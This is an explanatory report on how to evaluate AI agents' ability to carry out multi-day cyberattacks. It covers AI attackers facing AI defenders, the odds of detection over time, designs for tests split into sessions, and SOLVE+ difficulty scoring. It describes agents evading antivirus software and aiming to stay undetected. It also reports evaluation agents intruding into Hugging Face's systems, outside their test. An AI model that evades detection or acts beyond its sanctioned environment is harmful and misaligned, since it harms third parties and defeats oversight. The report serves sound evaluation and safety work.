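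Finding the flag also confirms to the agent that it has succeeded. Models had no such signal when AISI's engineers asked them to look for flaws in the platform's source code. They reported many flaws as serious, but a lot of these were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took more human time than any other part of the exercise. An intruder would have to sort them by trying to exploit them, and each failed attempt could set off an alarm.

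AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges have no defensive tools and nobody to respond to alerts, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would trigger them. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

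It matters whether a test ignores noise, because agents make a lot of it. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, report that agents solved their tasks in 68.4% of runs, but did so without a lapse in discretion in only 43.8%, as judged by other AI models. Liu and colleagues added antivirus software and honeypots (decoys that alert the defender when touched) to some of their networks. Agents often evaded the antivirus software by rewriting their attack, but they repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

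### RAND's comparison of agents with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps less skilled people carry out attacks. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

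Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. The AI's refusals may have reduced the benefit, since half of the participants with AI encountered at least one.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the models solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with hung processes.

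This is good evidence that a novice with an agent can now complete attacks that technical users with chatbots failed to complete in 2025. It doesn't show how much of the change came from better models, because the second test also let the models run commands themselves. The targets were also passive, so the result is weak evidence of how a novice would do against a company that is watching its network.

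In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on the target. This carry-over made the score less reliable but also showed an ability that a reset would have hidden.

Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders because CTFs are becoming so easy that they can't distinguish between strong models, and the same may soon be true of passive ranges. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which attack-only tests don't measure. They accept that tests with active defenders would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

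### Experiments with active defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on four networks, first alone and then against AI defenders using either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. On the two simpler networks, each run lasted an hour and the attacker collected flags. On the two professional ranges, the researchers set no time limit and counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

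| Network | Defender | What the attacker got | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags | 1 hour |
| 6 machines | On one machine | 4 of 6 flags | 1 hour |
| 6 machines | Controlling every machine | Nothing | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | On one machine | 18–21 of 30 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | Controlling every machine | Nothing | 1 hour |
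| Enterprise range | None | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 11 min |
| Enterprise range | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines | 12 h 9 min |
| Enterprise range | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 45 min |
| Military intelligence range | None | 16 machines, some outside the planned 15 | About 48 hours over several sessions |
| Military intelligence range | Opus 4.6 | Nothing | 6 h 53 min |
| Military intelligence range | alias2-mini | Nothing | 4 h 39 min |

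A defender on a single machine barely helped, because the attacker went round it. A defender that controlled every machine stopped the attack completely, in one case for $1.31. But on the 30-machine network, it blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The score counted only flags, so the defender would have lost no points for shutting out customers and staff as well, which a real company could not tolerate for long. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier contests between AI agents in which defenders also earned points for keeping services running. It reports no statistically significant advantage for either attack or defence.

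On the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the network's passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. The attacker still took over the network, though it needed almost three times as long and controlled fewer machines. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but then locked itself out and saved no machines.

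The defenders may deserve only part of the credit for their apparent win on the military range. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attack. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, both already part of the range, kept the attacker out. The defended runs were also shorter. The researchers stopped both within seven hours because the attacker was no longer making progress. Without defenders, the attacker controlled only three machines after its first session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, and needed days to take the rest. It also made little progress in some of those undefended sessions, so an intruder who kept coming back might have got in despite the defenders.

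Other features of the experiment favoured the defence. On the professional ranges, defenders knew the whole network and had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this probably made detection look easier than it would be against a careful intruder. They tested each defender only once on each professional range, so another run could have ended differently.

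AI defenders also vary too much to serve as a standard opponent. In a benchmark by the security company Simbian, the best of 11 models found, on average, 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behaviour (Security Today, 2026). An attacker that beats such a defender might still fail against an experienced human team. The UK government warns in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use, and this applies to defence as much as to attack.

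### How duration can hurt an attacker

A long campaign gives defenders more time to notice it. If each day carries the same independent chance d of detection, the chance of going unseen for n days is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

At 10% a day, about 23% of campaigns would pass two weeks unseen, since 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23. At 1% a day, 87% would.

The chance of detection varies across real intrusions. Kutscher's median dwell time of 14 days would correspond to a daily chance of about 5%. If every intruder faced that chance, only about one intrusion in 400 would last 122 days. But 122 days was the median for espionage, so spies must face a much lower daily chance of detection than most intruders.

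Targets also differ in how well they detect intruders. Suppose half of all companies have a 20% chance of detecting an intruder each day and the other half never do. The average is still 10% on the first day, but 52% of campaigns would go undetected for two weeks instead of 23%. AISI saw a similar difference on its own cloud platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

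The risk of detection also changes during a campaign. It is probably high while an intruder scans the network and guesses passwords, lower once the intruder has working accounts, and higher again when large amounts of data leave the network. Evidence can also build up, as it did when Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage group from a pattern of requests that each looked harmless.

An agent's poor memory can also make it easier to detect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that in sessions of more than eight hours, compaction discarded passwords and earlier findings, so the attacker scanned the same machines again. Each repeated scan gave the defender another chance to notice the attacker. Better records would therefore help an intruder stay hidden as well as save work.

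If an agent's risk of detection comes mainly from its actions, finishing sooner may not reduce that risk much. With a 0.1% chance of detection per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of going undetected, whether it takes an afternoon or a month. Speed would still help the agent by giving the company's staff less time to respond.

### Why a fixed factor can't correct a score

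Because of caps and resets, tests don't show what an agent could do with more effort and saved state. They also don't show how hard a real target would be to enter or how its owner would respond, because the test conditions are favourable. The resulting errors concern different things, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

An evaluator also can't correct a score by multiplying it by a fixed number. A tight cap can reduce a capable model's score to zero, as it would on The Last Ones, and no multiplier can correct a zero. The factor needed to account for defenders depends on the defence. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it would be 0 when a defender controlled all 30 machines and about 1 when the defender protected only one.

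The two errors can also affect each other. A six-hour limit would have let the attacker finish on the undefended enterprise range but cut off the 12-hour defended run about halfway through. An evaluator who added a defender and kept that limit might have concluded that the defence stopped the attacker, when it only slowed the attacker down.

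## How could an evaluation observe multi-day operation?

Raising the cap on a single run does not reveal most of the abilities a long campaign needs, because they depend on saved state or a changing target. Evaluators could observe more of these abilities by splitting a test into sessions and controlling what happens between them. Researchers already do this with personal assistants and programming agents, but rarely with agents attacking a simulated network.

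### Clearing the context and keeping the rest

The simplest design stops an agent after a fixed number of tokens, clears its context, and starts a new session with the same notes in the same network. It measures how well the agent resumes. To separate the value of the notes from the value of the access already gained, the evaluator also has to run versions that reset one or both. Suppose these are the shares of runs that finish within ten sessions of 10 million tokens:

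| | Network kept | Network reset |
|---|---|---|
| Notes kept | 60% | 40% |
| Notes deleted | 35% | 20% |

When the network doesn't change, the notes raise the completion rate by 25 percentage points. If a single uninterrupted run of 100 million tokens finished 70% of the time, the interruptions would lower the completion rate by 10 points.

That makes five versions. At the highest price AISI paid, about $60 for 50 million tokens, ten runs of each would cost up to $6,000, but ten runs are too few to tell 60% from 35%. Fifty runs of each would usually be enough and cost up to $30,000. The ten sessions within a run don't count as separate observations, because a mistake in one can spoil the rest. For this reason, Froger and colleagues calculated their margins of error from whole sequences of tasks.

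Snapshots can reduce how much of a long evaluation has to be rerun. To train a model, Froger and colleagues let it work until it had about 100,000 tokens of history, then saved the complete state of the agent and its environment. They started eight continuations from each saved point. Only about a quarter of the earlier tasks had succeeded, so the continuations inherited many real mistakes. An evaluator could run the early sessions once and start every version of the test from the same saved state.

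An agent without notes may also succeed by finding the same information again, for example by reopening the document where the first session found a password. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, guarded against this in tests of customer service, IT operations and personal assistance. They planted a fact in one session, required it in a later one, and used software to check that the agent couldn't get it any other way. Agents without memory failed every task that needed a planted fact, although they solved 83–100% of the others. Agents with memory solved 55–100% of the easiest tasks that needed a planted fact.

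In early trials, some agents also issued a refund in the session that was only supposed to mention it, and the success was credited to the next session. Mishra and Mishra then counted a success only if the agent achieved it during the session they were scoring. An evaluator using a range that keeps its state needs the same rule to measure what each session contributed.

### Giving one agent another's records

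An evaluator can measure handovers by stopping one agent halfway and giving its notes and access to another. The evaluator should test every pairing of a model that writes the notes with a model that continues from them. If every model does badly with one model's notes, those notes are poor, but if one model does badly with everyone's notes, the problem is probably the model reading them. Each model should also resume from its own notes and without any notes.

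Four models can be combined in 16 ways, with one model running the first half and the same or another model running the second. Twenty runs of each combination would take 320 second halves but only 80 first halves, since all four second-half models can start from the same snapshot. At 10 million tokens per half, this comes to 4 billion tokens, which would cost up to $4,800 at AISI's highest price. Also testing each second-half model without notes would add 80 second halves.

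An evaluation that carries over notes from an earlier session also has to carry over the state of the network. If the evaluator resets the network, the notes will describe accounts that no longer exist, and the test will mostly measure how the model reading them handles outdated information.

### Planting a false record

An evaluator can change one entry in a snapshot's notes and record whether the agent finds the error, how many tokens it uses before finding it, and whether it corrects the notes. A false dead end, such as a note that an important server is empty, is a better test than a wrong password.

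The evaluator should compare runs with the false entry to runs with the true entry and to runs with no entry on the subject. An agent that does worse with the false entry than with none has relied too much on its notes. The evaluator should also count how often the agent rechecks true entries, because an agent that repeats all its earlier work would catch every error but save no work by keeping notes.

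Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to agents' memories at rates of 10% and 30%. At 30%, success fell by 25 points with one memory system, which combined a list of facts with a search of past sessions. Contradictory and irrelevant records had little effect.

Evaluators have to check what the agent does as well as what its notes contain. On tasks where a fact had changed, the search-based memory gave agents the correct value in 55 sessions, but they acted on it in only 30.

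Each run can be short, so the cost depends mainly on the number of runs. If agents catch the error about half the time, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 runs and about 10 with 100. A hundred runs of all three versions, at 10 million tokens each, would cost up to $3,600.

### Changing the network between sessions

Between two sessions, the evaluator might change a password, patch a server or delete an account the agent created. The test then measures how quickly the agent notices, whether it finds another way in, and whether it updates its notes. The evaluator can compare this run with one that continues from the same snapshot without the change, and with one in which a new agent starts on the changed network with no notes. If the new agent does better, the old notes are hindering the original agent.

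Results from Mishra and Mishra suggest that the form of the notes will matter. On tasks where a fact had changed, agents that searched their records for relevant passages succeeded 35–70% of the time, depending on the type of task. Agents that reread everything in order succeeded 95–100% of the time, because the order showed which value was newer. The evaluator also needs a record of the order, because a test can diagnose such failures only if it encodes which facts replace which, as *Your Agents Are Aging Too* points out.

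This design costs more in labour than in tokens, because someone has to check that each change still leaves a way through the network from wherever the agent has got to. A network with ten possible footholds and four possible changes has 40 combinations to check. Froger and colleagues faced a similar constraint when they arranged tasks so that completing one correctly never made a later one impossible. In one set, they could use only 95 of 160 tasks.

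### Simulating days

An evaluation can include a month's events without running for a month if the network has its own clock and the agent has a command to wait until a chosen time. When the agent waits, the scaffold pauses the model while other software carries out the events due by then, such as an administrator logging in, a password expiring, or a defender reading the day's logs. Some networks built by Liu and colleagues already have a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins, but only within a two-hour run.

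This design measures whether an agent waits when waiting is worthwhile, and how efficiently it does so. Suppose an administrator will log in after three days. An agent that checks once a day makes three checks, while one that checks every ten minutes makes 432. At 50,000 tokens per check, the first agent uses 150,000 tokens and the second uses 21.6 million. In an otherwise identical network, the administrator never logs in, so the agent should eventually try something else. An agent that always waits would do well in the first network but badly in this one.

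In simulated time, the model uses no tokens while it waits, but someone has to write software that produces believable activity, and some programs won't work properly with an artificial clock. A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a simpler form of simulated time. The model receives data from a 30-day laboratory experiment in stages and predicts what will happen next. Its predictions can't affect the experiment, whereas an intruder's actions would affect what the defenders do the next day.

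None of these designs shows how an agent divides its effort among targets. To observe that, the evaluator would have to put several networks in one test and let the agent choose among them.

### How SOLVE+ scores a whole operation

Longer tests are hard to compare unless evaluators can say how difficult they are. Irregular designed its SOLVE+ scale to rate that difficulty and published version 0.5 in September 2026. Scenario designers score a scenario's difficulty before any model attempts it, using written guidelines and review by colleagues.

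They give each step a score from 0 to 10 for each of five abilities: finding software flaws, turning flaws into attacks, gathering information, deceiving people, and staying hidden. If those scores are c₁ to c₅, the step's difficulty is

s = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4).

For example, a step that scores 3.0 for building an attack and 1.9 for staying hidden has an overall score of 3.2. To get the scenario's total, the designers combine the scores of its n steps in the same way, with n − 1 in place of 4, and add one-fifth of its orchestration score, o.

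Irregular's ten-step APT29 example comes from a MITRE exercise in which the attackers quickly take whatever they can reach, decide whether the victim is worth more effort, and then set up stealthy long-term access. Orchestration adds 4.2/5 = 0.84 to the total of 5.4, and the steps add the other 4.56.

Since e^4.56 ≈ 96, the exponentials of the ten steps' scores must add up to about 96 + 9 = 105. Moving to a second machine scores 3.4 and contributes 30. Collecting data and copying it out scores 3.0 and contributes 20, and a later round of collection scores 0.8 and contributes 2. The remaining seven steps contribute about 53, roughly what they would if each scored 2.0. On Irregular's scale, even the hardest step is "easy", but the whole operation is "medium", suitable for an experienced security researcher.

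### Does the two-point limit undervalue duration?

Despite the limit on orchestration, a long operation can score highly if it has many difficult steps. Before counting orchestration, ten steps that each score 3.0 total 5.3, and a hundred total 7.6.

Elapsed time alone does not raise this part of the score. Waiting two weeks or reading last week's notes may require none of the five abilities, and a step that scores 0 contributes e⁰ − 1 = 0. In the last step of the APT29 exercise, for example, software left on the first machine runs after a restart, and the formula's inputs would be the same whether the restart came an hour or a month later. The orchestration score does cover keeping a plan coherent over an operation's full duration, but the same two points must also cover the variety of tools and environments.

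Irregular considered treating orchestration like the other abilities, as an extra step in the sum. The APT29 exercise would then score 5.1, compared with 5.4 under Irregular's formula. If orchestration scored 10 and the other steps stayed the same, the total would be 10.0, compared with 6.6 under Irregular's formula. Irregular's formula therefore gives more weight to modest coordination and far less to extreme coordination.

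SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people, though. An agent whose context has been cleared remembers nothing of the previous day's work, whereas a person remembers most of it. Two points may therefore be about right for people but too low for agents. Evaluators could check this by giving both groups the same steps, once in a single session and once spread over ten sessions. If the agents' success rate fell much further than the people's, that would be a reason to score duration separately. Doing so would fit Irregular's advice to look at the separate scores, because, as Irregular warned in an earlier preview, a single total could mislead.

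### Which tests keep state?

The tests that keep the most state between sessions are outside cybersecurity. In *MemoryArena* (2026), once a session ends, an agent has only what its memory system saved from it. For example, it may need to remember which camera it bought when it later chooses a lens. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) carries both the agent's memory and the state of the applications into the next session. The evaluators never repair a mistake, so if an agent deletes something it needs later, the later failure counts.

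| Test | Type of task | What one session leaves for the next |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues | Attacks on eight company networks | Nothing |
| AISI's ranges | Attacks on simulated networks | Nothing |
| CyScenarioBench, Irregular | Ten long attack scenarios | Not stated |
| *MemoryArena* | Linked everyday tasks | Saved memory |
| *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* | Personal assistance | Saved memory and application state |
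| Froger and colleagues | Smartphone tasks and software repairs | Conversation and files, plus application state on the smartphone |
| Mishra and Mishra | Customer service, IT operations, personal assistance | Saved memory and changes to the simulated business |

A few cyber experiments have saved an agent's state so that it could continue later. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attacked one range over several sessions, and Lovelace and colleagues resumed paused runs from a database. But neither group compared the same agent with and without its saved state on those long targets, so their results don't show how much the saved state helped.

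CyScenarioBench is the nearest thing to a standard test of whole operations. Irregular designed it to include recovery from "state inconsistencies", where the agent's picture of the network no longer matches the network. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The report does not state the budget or what Irregular reset between attempts. Only one scenario remains unsolved, so the suite will soon need longer or harder ones.

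System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, set thresholds in terms of whole operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reserves its higher cyber risk tier for models that can run operations autonomously with "adaptive persistence". It places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier. The card's four tests of cyber capability all involve finding or exploiting flaws in individual programs, and it doesn't say what Anthropic reset between trials. The tests are therefore better evidence about the technical skills in the higher tier's definition than about persistence.

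Of the four, ExploitBench comes slightly closer to a campaign. Its agents attack a browser component and earn up to 16 markers of progress within 300 turns. In half of Anthropic's runs, the software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. This raised the average from 11.80 markers to 12.61. The prompt resembles the "Go on" messages in Operation Snowball, but the model still had its whole conversation in view, so it never had to resume work from notes.

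OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold. One of the two ways to reach it is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI also used ExploitBench, with a different scoring rule that pools the markers earned across five attempts. If one attempt earns markers 1 to 6 and another earns 4 to 9, the model gets credit for nine. Full success in any attempt earns all 16. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that prior exposure to the flaws inflated the result. The pooled score combines work from separate attempts, none of which could use what another had found.

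Single-task scores may become a worse guide to multi-session ability as training changes. When Froger and colleagues trained a model on isolated tasks, its average reward during training rose by 3%. When they trained on the same tasks placed after a long history, the average reward rose by 91%. A developer could therefore make an agent much better at prolonged work without improving its scores on isolated tasks much.

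### The hazard of long evaluations

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation intruded into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. METR later counted roughly 700 agents over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Longer tests give agents more opportunities to act outside the test. If each day of running carried an independent 0.1% chance of a serious incident, a 30-day run would have a 3% chance of at least one, and fifty such runs would have a 78% chance. Preserving the test environment's state adds to the danger because anything an agent has installed there remains.

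Simulated time reduces the exposure, since a simulated month might take only a few hours. Splitting a test into sessions, instead of doing one long run, lets staff inspect the notes, the network and any running programs before they allow the agent to continue. These inspections take skilled labour, which could easily cost more than the tokens.

After incidents of this kind, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, and its monitoring now alerts staff who can stop a run. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. Some evaluators may decide that certain multi-day tests aren't worth running on the most capable models. They can learn much from weaker models first, including whether the test works.

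### What a published result should state

An evaluation report should list every limit on a run, including limits on sessions and simulated time, and how many runs each limit stopped. It should also state separately whether the evaluator cleared the agent's context, its notes, the network, and any accounts outside the network, because an agent in a "fresh environment" could have a rebuilt network and old notes. The report should include any messages that a person or program sent the agent between sessions.

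The version of the test also matters. Anthropic ran 869 ExploitGym tasks, while the benchmark's original results cover 898. Anthropic published its scores at both two and six hours, which is more informative than a single score. Liu and colleagues go further and plot success against the number of turns, to show whether success was still rising at the cap.

A complete statement can be short, as in this hypothetical example: "We ran the agent 20 times, for up to 12 sessions of 10 million tokens each. We cleared its context after every session, kept its notes and the network, and changed one password after session 4. Seven runs had finished by session 6 and nine by session 12. Six used all 12 sessions without finishing, and the agent gave up in the other five."

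This gives a success rate of 45%, up 10 points over the last doubling of sessions. If all six unfinished runs had succeeded with more sessions, the rate would have reached 75%. The evaluator hasn't found the minimum informative budget, so the result doesn't show the limit of what the agent can do.
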